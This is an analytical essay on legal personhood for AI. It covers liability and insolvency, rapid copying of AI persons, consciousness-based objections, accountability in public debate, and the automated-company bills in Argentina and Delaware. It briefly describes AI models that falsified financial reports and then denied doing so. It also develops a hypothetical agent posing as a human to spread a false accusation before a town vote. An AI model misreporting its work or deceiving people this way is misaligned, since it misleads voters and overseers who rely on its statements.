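Bryson, Diamantis and Grant expect firms to give AI persons the work that carries the most legal risk. Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) gives the example of a driverless car that is its own legal person. The manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, but that would be an empty formality if the car owned nothing.

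Lawmakers could avoid the Tin Council's problem by deciding in advance who pays when an AI person cannot. Under Brensing's proposal, a holding company would bear ultimate liability, and Arbel and colleagues would let courts pursue owners who left an A-corp with too little money. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant concede that very careful planning might produce ways to hold robots to their duties. Their Tin Council example is therefore a strong argument against a hasty statute but a weaker one against proposals that name a human who has to pay.

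### A defendant with nobody behind it

If an AI has no owner, a court looking for a person behind it to hold liable will find nobody. Someone would have to represent the AI in the lawsuit. The law could make the AI's creators fund an account for claims, but the AI could spend or lose the money. If it then could not pay a claim, it could not apologise or go to prison as an insolvent human can.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant compare harm by an AI person with harms that the law already handles. A householder can insure against a flood, and the victim of a dog bite can sue the dog's owner. An AI person could leave a victim worse off than either, because it would take over a human's legal responsibility without being able to discharge it. They call this gap in the law a "legal lacuna", and they are sure that people would exploit it, since anyone could easily make AI persons.

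Advocates reply that companies can't be jailed either. According to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), Harari objected that prison means nothing to a machine, and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, answered that the state could fine, disable or dissolve an AI entity. But a court can jail a company's executives, and it can disable software without first granting it personhood. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, adds that nobody knows whether fining an AI works like fining a human. The experiments with simulated fines suggest that it sometimes does. Even if fines deter an AI, the victim's compensation still depends on what assets the AI has left.

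Advocates have a stronger argument when they say that refusing personhood does nothing about ownerless systems. Brensing argues that naming the developer or owner becomes a formality once an AI pursues its own goals, because that person no longer makes the decisions. That loss of control matters less while the person exists, because courts can still make them pay under strict or vicarious liability. If nobody is left, personhood would give the victim a defendant, but Rajagopalan's objection that the defendant might have no assets still applies.

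### Copies in the service of capital

Bryson also argued in a May 2026 blog post, *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, that if the law gave responsibility to something a manufacturer could copy quickly, it would become "just a vector of power for capital". Whoever could pay for the most copies would have the most legal persons working for them. Some of the largest AI models are harder to copy, but Bryson considers those corporate infrastructure and says that corporations are not people either.

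A firm can already register a hundred subsidiaries, but a subsidiary can do nothing until somebody works for it, whereas an AI person would supply its own labour. Brakel, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, says a firm could set up an AI entity to take risks that the firm itself would avoid, and let the entity fail if things went wrong. Brakel also worries that armies could blame war crimes on AI weapons. The US Defense Department's law of war manual, which Bryson, Diamantis and Grant quote, rules this out by placing legal duties on the people who use a weapon and none on the weapon.

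Advocates of AI personhood cite the company as proof that personhood can work without consciousness. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, use the same precedent to argue against robot rights. They think corporate rights are the best analogy for robot rights, and that the main effect of corporate rights has been to weaken workers, consumers and voters by giving capital more influence over politics and law. This criticism applies to companies as much as to AI persons. Someone who thinks company law has done more good than harm will not be persuaded by it, though they might still hesitate to grant personhood to entities that can be copied quickly.

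### No lasting subject to hold the rights

The fullest recent statement of the opposing case is *The Rights Monster* (2026), by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute. They consider two ways an AI might become a person. It might deserve rights for its own sake, as a natural person does, or the law might treat it as a juristic person for convenience. The distinction is old. Pope Innocent IV is traditionally credited with the idea of the *persona ficta*, or fictional person, which he used in about 1250 to explain how a monastery could hold rights. He held that these rights differed in kind from a human's because a monastery has no soul.

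Hoel and Aguirre give consciousness the role that the soul once had. They argue that the law recognises humans as natural persons because each is a rational being who has good and bad experiences and remains the same subject over time, and that an AI would have to meet the same standard. They think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. Hoel and Aguirre argue that even if these systems have some form of consciousness, it does not belong to one enduring individual, and that this problem grows as AI systems come to work in swarms. A popular chatbot holds many conversations at once, so a right to life might belong to the stored model, each conversation, or the character that all the conversations share.

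The weaker part of this argument is the claim that current systems are probably not conscious. In *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI*, Hoel himself writes that the case for AI consciousness has grown stronger over the past year because of new studies and changes in how the systems are built. Within the industry, Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, says current systems are not conscious, while Anthropic treats the question as open, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026).

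The argument about an enduring subject depends on how engineers build AI, not on settling that dispute. A system with one continuous memory and no copies might be enough of an individual to avoid the objection. It might still fail in court, because judges have rejected applicants with a better claim to be lasting, conscious subjects. Chesterman recalls that American courts acknowledged the intelligence of two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, but refused them personhood on the grounds that rights presuppose duties. Critics pointed out that infants have no duties either.

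None of this is an argument against treating an AI as a juristic person. Suleyman claims more broadly in Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) that the law rests on "the presence of an inner life" because it tests for motive, intention and judgment. That describes a murder trial well, but it doesn't fit a company, which can break a contract or pay a fine without having any experiences. The consciousness argument therefore works against people who claim rights for an AI's own sake, and Hoel and Aguirre need a different argument against those who only want people to be able to sue it.

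### Companies with no humans in them

The argument concerns companies run by machines with no human members, an idea under consideration in Delaware. Over several hundred years, companies have acquired many of the rights of persons. Hoel (2026) warns in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that an AI running a company would inherit all of these rights, including the right to spend money on elections.

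Hoel's underlying point is that rights exist to free their holder from control. If an AI owns its money, for example, a supervisor who dislikes how the AI spends it can no longer take it away. Advocates of personhood are right that property gives a court something to seize, but the court has to wait until the AI has acted unlawfully. If the AI is itself property, its supervisor can step in earlier and for any reason. Alexander and Simon's reply that an off-switch is compatible with AI rights covers the most dangerous cases, but not this everyday control.

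Hoel and Aguirre also expect any rights given to AIs to expand, which is the "rights monster" of their paper's title. People see an AI as a person much more readily than they do a company, and an AI can argue for itself. Some AIs would use each right to press for the next, until they had something close to natural personhood whether or not they were conscious.

The evidence on public opinion is mixed, but attachment to chatbots has not yet produced broad support for AI rights. Brakel reports that more than a hundred people attended a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet, a retired Anthropic model. But in a June 2026 poll that Brakel also cites, 77% of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. If rights do expand, the first push may come from businesses that would profit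 from them.

A legislature could try to stop the expansion by granting an AI only the rights to own property and make contracts. This would be easier with a new legal status than with an ordinary company. The American constitution protects a company's free speech, and a state cannot remove that protection just because an AI runs the company.

Advocates also point out that legal status can be revoked. Brensing counts this as an advantage over moral status, which people usually think of as permanent. Chesterman observes that the circle of legal persons "rarely shrinks". Both are right, because individual companies are routinely dissolved, but abolishing a whole class of legal persons would be much harder once its members owned property, had human business partners and could pay for lawyers.

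### What a human owner changes

The enforcement problems mainly affect AI persons without a human owner. A company without members, as Bayern described, might have nobody to represent it in court, refill its account or close it down. The same is true of Leibo and colleagues' Chartered Autonomous Entity if it has outlived its founder. An A-corp would have owners named in a public register, who could do all three. The objection to companies run only by machines is also much weaker for A-corps, although an owner who never looked at the accounts would provide little oversight.

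AI personhood could shield humans from blame whether or not the AI has an owner, and perhaps more when it does. An ownerless AI protects whoever set it up and walked away. An owner with limited liability is protected for as long as the AI operates, and also keeps the profits. Making owners pay without limit would remove that protection, but victims would then rely on the owner's money, and the AI's separate legal status would do little for them.

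Copying is a problem for every form of AI personhood, since a human owner can multiply AI persons as easily as an ownerless AI can copy itself. Doubts about whether penalties affect an AI also apply to every form, but they matter less if the AI has an owner, because a fine can then put pressure on a human even if it doesn't affect the software. Rights are most likely to expand where the AI holds them directly, and somewhat less likely where they belong to a company that humans own.

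### Keeping a human in charge

Hoel and Aguirre would require natural persons to control AI systems. They would also require each AI to be registered and its decisions to be readable by humans in court, so that nobody could use it to avoid liability. After an incident like the Medicare breach, readable records would help a court separate what the company's staff had ordered from what the agent had decided. *Operational Agency* (2026), which has a similar aim, calls AI personhood an "opaque" legal fiction and proposes a "permeable" one, a framework of evidence for tracing liability through the machine to the people whose choices it carries out. Both proposals would work less well if the AI's written reasoning were inaccurate.

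Chesterman thinks that states could give AI systems legal personality but should not do so now. He would instead make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security against possible harm. He sees no commercial need for AI persons, because American law already recognises contracts made by software. A mistake by the software binds its user, much as a slip of the pen binds the writer. Chesterman would allow companies for AI systems if they proved necessary, provided that any limit on liability was transparent and subject to ordinary company law, an arrangement fairly close to an A-corp.

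Human control could easily become nominal. One employee might be the registered controller of ten thousand agents and understand almost nothing of what they do. The best answer is to make the employer pay for any harm the agents cause, which gives it a reason not to run more agents than it can supervise. That reason disappears if the controller has died or never registered, so a rule that only humans answer in law would still need insurance, named heirs and a power to seize abandoned software.

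Hoel and Aguirre also want developers to adopt "qualiaphobic" neural networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Hoel suggests altering networks so that the leading theories of consciousness no longer apply to them, making them more like simple systems such as lookup tables, or breaking up any experience they might have. If this worked, a society could give AI systems duties without rights and not worry that it was repeating the injustice of slavery.

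In *The Moral Mandate for AI Non-consciousness*, Hoel responds to critics who compare keeping AI non-conscious to a lobotomy. He argues that it is closer to a prophylactic, since it would prevent a conscious being from coming into existence. The method is still a research programme, and it relies on theories that may all be wrong about what consciousness requires. Chesterman would reconsider personhood for a system that showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability, but developers who followed Hoel's advice would try never to build one.

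## The case that public debate needs speakers who can answer for what they say

Compulsory insurance and strict liability can ensure that somebody pays when an AI system does harm, but they do much less to repair public debate when the system has misled people. Suppose a town is deciding whether to sell its swimming pool to a property developer. Two days before the vote, an AI agent using an ordinary human name falsely claims on the town's online forum that a councillor has taken money from the developer. The law works well, and months later the campaign group that ran the agent pays the councillor £20,000. By then the town has voted, and the residents who believed the post never got to question whoever was behind it.

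Some philosophers conclude that anyone who speaks in public debate must be able to answer for what they say. Their argument would hold even if liability worked perfectly, and it concerns how people treat AI in conversation more than its legal status. It draws mainly on Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who fled Nazi Germany and settled in the United States, and Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who died in 2026. Other writers have since applied Arendt's and Habermas's ideas to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

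### Labour, work and action

Arendt (1958), in *The Human Condition*, divided human activity into labour, work and action. Labour keeps people alive. The poetry journal Jacket2 gives preparing food, cleaning and childbirth as examples. Work produces the lasting things people live among, from furniture and buildings to works of art. Action is what people do directly with one another, mostly by speaking, and Arendt thought politics consisted of it.

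Arendt argues that when people act, they show who they are, as distinct from what they are, meaning the qualities they share with others, such as being a nurse or a father of three. A resident who stands up at the pool meeting and accuses the councillor shows her neighbours something about herself. They may decide she is brave or spiteful, and she can't control which. The Marginalian (2017) quotes Arendt's remark that nobody knows whom they reveal by speaking, but a speaker "must be willing to risk the disclosure".

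Arendt compared the public world to a table, which connects the people sitting around it and keeps them apart. Everyone looks at the same thing from a different place. In the town, a swimmer, a taxpayer and the owner of the house next door each see the pool differently. Arendt thought people could be confident that something was real only when others also saw it from positions of their own. An AI agent can describe the pool from any of these positions, but it doesn't swim, pay local taxes or live next door.

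The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt* (2006) faults Arendt for treating economic questions as prior to politics and so leaving them out, which hides the power that some people have over others through money. *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?* (Ohly, 2024) offers a more flexible reading, in which one decision can involve several kinds of activity. On this reading, paying out tax money is not action, but a parliament acts when its members argue and vote about who should get it. A debate about selling a pool is therefore political even though it is about money.

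### Taking up political space without acting

Ohly, a German theologian, argues that AI cannot act politically but can still occupy the space in which people act. One reason he gives is that action begins something new among people, whereas a model's output follows from its training data and program. This is not very convincing, because human opinions also have causes. Ohly accepts that people form opinions from what they already know, but says that this does not determine whom they agree with. Anyone who thinks the brain is as subject to cause and effect as a computer will want a further argument.

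Ohly also says that ChatGPT cannot hold an opinion because it summarises both sides and commits to neither. Chatbots commonly did this when he wrote, but a model will argue for one side if its user asks it to. Ohly answers that a machine's firm choice would still come from calculation and not from negotiating with others.

His better argument is about identity. Human speakers differ from one another, but a language model that serves many users at once develops a different profile with each of them, so it mainly differs from itself. In the town, copies of one model could write posts for and against the sale on the same evening. It would be hard to say which side the model was on, and no copy would have to live with the result. Like Hoel and Aguirre's argument about lasting subjects, this one depends on how engineers build AI.

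Ohly thinks machines that cannot act can still displace people who do. He imagines a government that abolishes elections because an AI predicts citizens' future wishes more accurately than they can. The government would then have to enforce the prediction whenever it conflicted with what citizens wanted now, and its only justification would be that earlier predictions had come true. His less remote example is a public office that uses a language model both to reject applications and to process the appeals. An applicant could go through the whole procedure without reaching anyone who could reconsider the decision.

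Software can also make public opinion hard to judge. Jungherr and Schroeder (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the public arena*, argue that public debate makes citizens visible to politicians and to one another. If 400 of the 500 posts about the pool came from AI agents, councillors could badly misjudge how many residents cared. Feofanov (2026), in *The Synthetic Public*, treats such manufactured opinion as a threat to democratic deliberation. Jungherr and Schroeder add that models tend towards the average of their training data, so a resident who asks one to improve an angry letter may lose the odd details that made it worth reading. They choose not to commit to any single ideal of political debate, so people who reject Arendt's account of action can still share these worries.

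Once people know that a voice may be artificial, they also have reason to doubt real ones. Ohly points out that a speaker can then disown their words by claiming that a machine produced them. He recommends that people limit their use of channels where they cannot tell whether they are talking to a human, and he considers meeting face to face the safest way to talk about politics. This advice could work in a town but not in a country of 50 million people, and even in a town, residents who work evenings or cannot leave home would have less of a say.

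### Truth, rightness and sincerity

Habermas made his name with a history of the public sphere, which he traced to the coffee houses and salons of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. His later theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, holds that speakers implicitly guarantee that they could give good reasons for their claims if challenged. For example, a woman who warns a skater that the ice is thin claims that this is true, that it is right for her to give the warning, and that she is sincere. The skater can challenge any of these claims.

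Habermas distinguished speech that aims at understanding from strategic speech, which uses other people to get something. If the woman lies about the ice, her plan works only because the skater takes her words for an honest warning. Habermas thought all hidden strategic speech depended on honest speech in this way. The campaign group's post about the councillor also worked because readers took it for a neighbour's sincere accusation.

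Monti (2024), in *AI Enters Public Discourse*, asks which of the three claims a language model can support. He concludes that its claims to truth are second-hand, because the model takes them from texts people wrote and cannot check them against the world. It also cannot judge whether a remark is right or appropriate, because that requires relationships with people who share a social life. People test sincerity by comparing what somebody says with what they do, and a chatbot cannot be tested this way because it only writes. Monti therefore regards language models as authors of original text but not as responsible speakers.

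AI agents have since made part of this analysis out of date. An agent can search the council's accounts and cite the page that supports its claim, which is roughly what a journalist would do if challenged. People can also compare what an agent does with what it says. When the models in the financial manager experiment denied having falsified their reports, the researchers could show that the denials were false. This comparison shows whether an agent's statements match its conduct, but not whether the agent believes them.

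The claim to rightness is the hardest for an AI agent to support. A resident who accuses the councillor can say that the pool is hers too, that she will have to live with the decision, and that he is free to accuse her in return. Monti stresses this last point. Habermas worried that parents who chose their children's genes would create people who could never have an equal relationship with their designers, and Monti thinks a similar inequality separates language models from the people who talk to them. Participants in a debate have to be able to exchange roles, but if the councillor accused the agent of corruption, it would have no standing in the town to lose.

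Philosophers dispute Habermas's theory. He never convincingly showed that there are exactly three claims, and the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that only the claim to truth is essential to what a sentence means. If Heath is right, readers can understand an AI's post without asking about its sincerity or its right to speak. But voters deciding whether to act on an accusation still have good reason to ask who is making it and why.

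### Who answers for the false accusation

If a neighbour had posted the accusation, residents could have asked her how she knew. She might have named a witness, or admitted that she had heard it from a friend. An AI agent can also reply, but its explanation, like a model's written reasoning, may not match the process that led to the post. The campaign group could say what it had told the agent to do, but it might not know why the agent chose this councillor or this story.

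Shame depends much more on the speaker being human. The neighbour probably wants people in the town to think well of her, and she would have to face the councillor in the supermarket. An agent can produce an apology, but it doesn't have to live among the people it misled, and its operator can rename it the same day. Residents could shame the campaign group if they knew who ran it, but the group would probably blame the software, and some residents might accept that.

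A retraction would be easier to get from the agent than from the neighbour, because the agent's operator could delete or correct the post within seconds, while a proud human might refuse for years. But when a human accuser takes back what she said, readers learn that the person who knew most about the accusation no longer stands by it. They learn much less from an agent's corrected post, and another copy of the agent could repeat the accusation the next day.

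A human whom residents can identify could therefore supply most of what is missing. Monti proposes that anyone who brings AI text into a debate should disclose where it came from and be ready to defend it if challenged. He wants stricter disclosure in formal politics, because citizens in a democracy are supposed to make their own laws. Without people who answer for AI text, he warns, debate would fill with "rogue discourse", text that affects others as speech does but for which nobody is responsible.

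Monti would divide responsibility for what a model writes case by case among company owners, developers, users and the people who share the text. He does not think one person can take over all of it. The councillor might then have to pursue the campaign group, the developer and thirty residents who passed the post on, each of whom could blame the others. Treating whoever runs an agent as the author of its posts would be simpler. That may be harsh on a user whose agent does something unexpected, but it gives the town somebody to question before the vote.

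Legal personhood is also least helpful here. A court could fine an AI person for the post and use the AI's money to compensate the councillor, but residents would still have no one at the meeting to question or shame. The thin identity that Arbel and colleagues propose would be more useful because it would point residents to a human they could question.

### Counterfeit people

The agent in the town also pretended to be human. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (2023) called such systems counterfeit people, accused the companies that make them of vandalism, and said the companies should be liable for it. The term compares these systems to forged money, which harms the shopkeeper who accepts it and also everyone else, because they have to start checking their notes.

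Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes the essay's argument about democracy, which depends on the informed consent of the governed. Counterfeit people would let the richest and most powerful companies, governments and individuals control everyone else's attention by playing on their fears. Some people would support policies that made them even easier to manipulate, while others would stop paying attention altogether. Dennett thought these systems could also escape their makers' control because, unlike nuclear bombs, they can reproduce. He wanted to outlaw making counterfeit people or passing them on, with severe penalties for anyone who removed the watermarks identifying them.

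The philosopher Eric Schliesser called the essay alarmist (Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*), and how well AI speakers persuade people has to be tested in experiments and field studies. The essay's argument is also narrower than Ohly's because it is mainly about deception, so an agent that posted under the label "AI" would not be counterfeit. Such a label would have made residents more cautious about the accusation, but they still would not have known whom to ask about it.

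Several readers accused Dennett of contradicting himself. He had argued for decades that we may treat something as having beliefs and desires whenever this helps us predict what it will do, an approach he called the intentional stance. A chess player does this when she assumes the computer wants to take her queen. The readers asked why a chatbot is counterfeit if it is useful to treat it the same way. One reply on Daily Nous, which seems right, is that Dennett never said that everything with beliefs in this sense is a person, and that his theory treats consciousness and pain as separate matters. He could therefore accept that a chatbot has beliefs of a sort and still want to punish people who pass it off as human.

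### A tool or a colleague

In *Tool or Colleague?*, Siraganian (2026) thinks the intentional stance has done more damage than this reply implies. Dennett sometimes presented it as a useful pretence and sometimes wrote that certain computers undeniably are intentional systems. Siraganian, a scholar of literature and law, finds the same shift in legal writers. They begin by noting that it helps to say a shopping bot "wanted" a bargain and end by treating the bot as an agent with its own intentions, forgetting that we can read purposes into a machine because people built it for a purpose. Siraganian agrees with the philosopher Mary Midgley, who wrote that nobody can treat something as both a tool and a colleague.

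Everyday language makes the mistake easy. Siraganian's main example is Ai-Da, a robot with cameras and a mechanical arm, promoted with publicity about "her" new painting style. Articles describe the robot as looking into a mirror and drawing self-portraits, although nobody has shown that it is aware of itself. People also mistake surprising results for signs of a mind, but unpredictability alone is weak evidence of one. In the town, a headline saying that an AI had accused a councillor would encourage the same mistake, because it would leave out the campaign group that started the agent.

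Siraganian contrasts this way of thinking with the legal scholar Christopher Stone's 1972 proposal that trees and rivers should have legal standing. Stone wanted people to use the law to act on their own concern for the environment, and he did not claim that a river intends anything. The contrast limits Siraganian's objection, because advocates of personhood as a means of control choose a legal status for its practical effects, much as Stone did. Her criticism applies better to people who infer what an AI is owed from how it feels to talk to one. She also cites the daily failures of Siri and ChatGPT, but that evidence gets weaker as the systems improve.

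Jessica Dai, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what it takes to be an agent. In a paper also titled *Beyond Personhood*, like Baeyaert's, Dai (2024) distinguishes two answers. On the "mechanistic" view, an agent is anything that represents the world, has goals and acts on the world to achieve them. Many AI systems qualify, but moral responsibility requires more. According to the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, a responsible agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have control over which one it takes.

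Dai argued that language models generally lack control, because a model can write that one action is better than another without being able to carry out either. This has become much less true now that AI agents send messages and spend money. The agent in the town could have withheld the accusation. But Dai also argued that a model that controls only its own sentences could answer for each of them but not for the wider patterns of harm they add up to, and that no penalty may be able to hold it to account. The simulated fines changed some models' behaviour, which counts somewhat against the last point.

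The "volitional" view, which Dai takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, holds that an agent acts on its own purposes and cares what kind of person its choices will make it. A computer is working out a company's payroll only because people use it for that, and if somebody used the same program to calculate the digits of pi, it would be doing that instead. The neighbour who accuses the councillor might ask herself whether she wants to be a person who spreads rumours. Dai doubts that any AI asks itself this, but admits that nobody can prove it does not.

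Dai proposes looking at the people who decided how a model should behave instead of asking whether the model is ethical. Developers often train models on the preferences of many paid reviewers, which turns choices about particular answers into general rules. Nobody consented to those rules in the way that losing voters accepted the election procedure beforehand. Residents of the town could ask why the developer had released a model willing to accuse named people without evidence, and who had a say in that decision. Humans can answer these questions, but the answers would not help anyone find out before the vote whether the accusation was true.

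### What listeners gain

The main reply to these arguments is that public speech serves listeners as well as speakers. Suppose an AI agent reads the council's accounts and finds that officials counted a £300,000 repair bill twice, which made the pool look much more expensive than it is. Residents are better off knowing this, whoever found it. Habermas's own ideal seems to support this reply, because participants in the public sphere were supposed to set aside a speaker's rank and consider only the argument. In practice, that public sphere excluded most women and workers. Someone who ignores a sound argument because a machine produced it could be accused of a similar prejudice.

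Monti accepts much of this. He thinks language models can explain difficult ideas, summarise opposing views and introduce points that everyone has overlooked. They can also help people who find it harder to take part because of a disability or a lack of practice in speaking and writing.

The reply is much stronger for claims that people can check for themselves. Anyone can compare the repair bill with the accounts, so it hardly matters who noticed the mistake. An accusation that a councillor took an envelope of cash in a car park is different, because readers have to rely on whoever claims to have seen it. The more listeners depend on a speaker's word, the more they need a speaker who can answer for it. Even checkable claims cause trouble in large numbers, since a resident with one free evening can look into two or three but not two hundred.

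Anonymous humans complicate the case for excluding AI speakers. A resident who posts under a false name also avoids being questioned or shamed, and many people value anonymity because it protects employees who expose wrongdoing. She still differs from the agent because she will live with the result of the vote, her neighbours may find out who she is, and she can write only so many posts. But a paid propagandist in another country has no stake in the pool either and may be just as hard to identify, so a consistent version of the argument has to object to the propagandist too. AI mainly increases the number of such speakers, because one person can now run hundreds of them cheaply.

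AI might also speak for particular people with their agreement. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which AI agents deliberate on behalf of human users, who rarely have time to do it themselves. Each agent then represents a person, which answers part of the objection. But a user who has not read what her agent argued may be unable to defend it. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that deliberating together builds abilities that citizens keep only through practice, and people who send an agent in their place get no practice. The political theorist Lowry Pressly asks, in the public abstract of his talk *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, what citizens may lose and gain when machines become their partners in deliberation.

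### Speaking through a spokesperson

Two thinkers would let nonhumans into politics on different terms. The French philosopher Bruno Latour argued that rivers, viruses and machines already shape political decisions and enter the debate through human spokespersons. A scientist speaks for a river much as a member of parliament speaks for voters, and others may doubt whether either does so faithfully. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner drew on Latour to argue that law and politics could recognise software agents and animals as actors.

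In later work that Siraganian quotes, Anna Beckers and Teubner focus on people and algorithms acting together, as when someone uses software to finish an email or trade shares. They think that algorithms already take part in political negotiations, at least indirectly, and that attributing an action to an algorithm "constitutes it as a person". Siraganian objects that this turns a description of how people currently use software into a reason for giving it a status. People could decide to use and describe it differently.

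Latour's version conflicts less with Arendt and Habermas than it first appears to. If a hydrologist tells the pool meeting that building on the site would flood the houses below, residents can ask to see her measurements. She represents the water in the debate and answers for what she says about it. An AI agent could take part in the same way, through someone who had checked its claims and was willing to defend them. But unlike a river, which needs somebody to speak for it, an AI agent can write and post its own sentences without a spokesperson.

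It is less clear how residents would question the partnerships that Beckers and Teubner describe. If the campaign group and its agent had acted as such a partnership, the group could say that the accusation came from the partnership and not from any of its members. The town could insist that the humans in a partnership answer for everything it does. That would restore an accountable speaker, but the idea of a joint person would then add little.

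## Bills for companies run by AI, and laws against AI personhood

Lawmakers have begun to decide which humans are responsible for a company run by an AI. Argentina's government and officials in the US state of Delaware have drafted laws for such companies, but neither draft had become law by early December 2026. At least three other US states forbid AI personhood.

### Argentina's automated company

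President Javier Milei's government sent its bill to the Argentine Senate at the start of June. El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* explains that the bill would replace a 1972 company law, and that most of the bill's 277 articles deal with other matters, such as online registration and new ways to finance start-ups. Argentine law does not currently provide for companies without people. Most companies need at least two members, who must be humans or organisations that humans represent, according to El Cronista.

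The bill's "automated company" would do business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and would need no employees for its ordinary operation. It would have to state this in its articles of association and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. In elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*, an official close to Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, gives the example of someone who develops an algorithm that writes news articles and sets it up as a company, which a newspaper then hires to supply articles. The official said Argentina would be a pioneer among countries, but also mentioned that Wyoming, Vermont and the Marshall Islands already had laws on automated companies. The claim is slightly overstated, since the Marshall Islands is also a country.

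If a company run by AI harmed somebody, it would pay compensation from its own assets. El Cronista points out that article 14, which deals with such damage, provides for nothing else. Pessarini reports in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»* that if the damage was intentional, victims could also claim the owners' personal wealth and prosecutors could charge the owners. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer quoted there, thinks this would be hard to apply, because a court would have to find malice or fault behind the act of an algorithm that has no will. Hattie raised the same problem about the Medicare breach.

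The bill is more modest than Milei's description of it as creating "non-human corporations". Corporate lawyers told Reuters that an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee its operations. The administrators of any company could let AI make decisions, but they would still have to supervise the results. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, said automated companies already existed in some forms and mentioned supermarkets without cashiers, which suggests that the term covers ordinary businesses that have replaced their staff with software.

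The bill may be less clear about the humans involved than those lawyers suggested. It also covers decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members hold digital tokens and vote under rules written into software, and it expressly requires these organisations to appoint human legal representatives. El Cronista contrasts this with the original rules for automated companies. The government needed the votes of senators who objected that a firm could hide behind its software, so Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, promised in August to amend the bill so that identifiable humans would be responsible. How much this would help victims depends on the final wording, because someone can be responsible for supervising a company without having to pay its debts.

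### Milei and Harari

Daily Maverick recounts the newspaper argument that made the bill known abroad. On 3 June, Milei and Sturzenegger wrote in the Financial Times that AI agents or robots would be able to own and run a company, with human shareholders optional. They described this kind of company as the successor to the limited liability company, which they traced to the Dutch East India Company of 1602. They also promised AI firms low corporate tax and no regulation of AI.

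Harari replied in the same newspaper. Besides his warning about a "master key" and his point that a machine doesn't fear prison, he made an argument about political power. The Dutch East India Company raised money from investors in Amsterdam, but it also ruled Batavia, now Jakarta, for its own profit and at great cost to the people who lived there. Harari thought a country that let AI run companies might become an "AI-state", in which non-human corporations could govern the inhabitants. Brakel quotes him as saying that such corporations might become the most successful in the world and would lobby politicians without any human directing them.

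In a statement from the president's office, Milei argued that personhood would make AI agents easier to govern because it would bring them inside the legal system, where the authorities could monitor them, seize their assets or withdraw their certification. He added that Harari's own book *Sapiens* praises limited liability as one of humanity's most ingenious inventions. Steven Boykey Sidley, the Daily Maverick columnist, disliked Milei's enthusiasm for deregulation but uneasily accepted his argument that personhood would make agents easier to govern. Sidley wrote that if an agent with no legal identity empties somebody's bank account, there is nobody to summon, fine or shut down.

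That is the best point on Milei's side, but it is hard to reconcile with his promise to leave AI unregulated, because monitoring a company and withdrawing its certification both require a regulator with rules to apply. The remark about *Sapiens* is weaker, since Harari can admire limited liability and still think it worked because humans ran the companies.

Harari's claim that no human would be left to hold accountable is a good objection to the Financial Times article, but it applies less to the bill, which keeps a human administrator. His argument about power applies to both, because a rich company with one human administrator could lobby politicians as effectively as a company with none. Suleyman sided with Harari and said agents should have "no more rights or freedoms than a laptop computer".

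### The safeguards that the bill leaves out

The bill draws on an academic paper by Emiliano Kargieman, the head of the Argentine satellite company Satellogic. According to Pessarini, Kargieman proposed oversight bodies, insurance, an off switch for the AI, and a committee of humans jointly liable with the company. The bill specifies none of these. The committee would probably matter most to a victim, because joint liability normally allows a claimant to recover the whole loss from any one of those liable, even if the company has no assets left. Arbel, speaking to Reuters, suggested adding a digital ID that AI agents would use when dealing with people and companies.

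A rival bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, comes closer to what Kargieman wanted. The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* would require every automated company to have at least one human living in Argentina who is accountable for its software operating lawfully and for its duties to the tax authorities, workers and consumers. Companies above a certain size or level of risk would have to insure against harm to others. All automated companies would have to keep records that let a court reconstruct important automated decisions.

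The rival bill would also give the company thirty days to find a replacement if the responsible human left. After that, its administrators, and any members who had agreed to the vacancy or tolerated it, would be personally liable for debts that arose while the post was empty. This would give the owners a strong reason to keep a human in the post, and is a more direct remedy than fining the company. It would not help if the owners had also died or disappeared.

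The government's own bill has stalled. El Día's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* reports that a Senate committee began hearings on 24 June and returned to the bill in August, when provincial officials complained that it would take over powers the constitution reserves to the provinces. At the end of September, Infobae's *El oficialismo hace cuentas en el Senado para destrabar el último lote* (2026) listed it among the bills on hold. By then the government's company inspectorate had introduced other parts of the reform by resolution, including electronic addresses and capital paid in crypto-assets, according to Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio*.

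Congress ended its ordinary session on 30 November. Milei called a special session for December, limited to the eleven matters listed in his decree. Infobae's *El Gobierno publicó el decreto de la convocatoria a extraordinarias* (2026) does not mention the company bill among them. Unless the government adds it, Congress cannot take it up before 2027.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

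Delaware has about a million inhabitants, but its company law matters far beyond the state. In 2022 it was the legal home of 68% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), from the Canadian law firm Fasken, gives this figure and estimates that fees and taxes from companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Texas and Nevada have recently begun to lure companies away.

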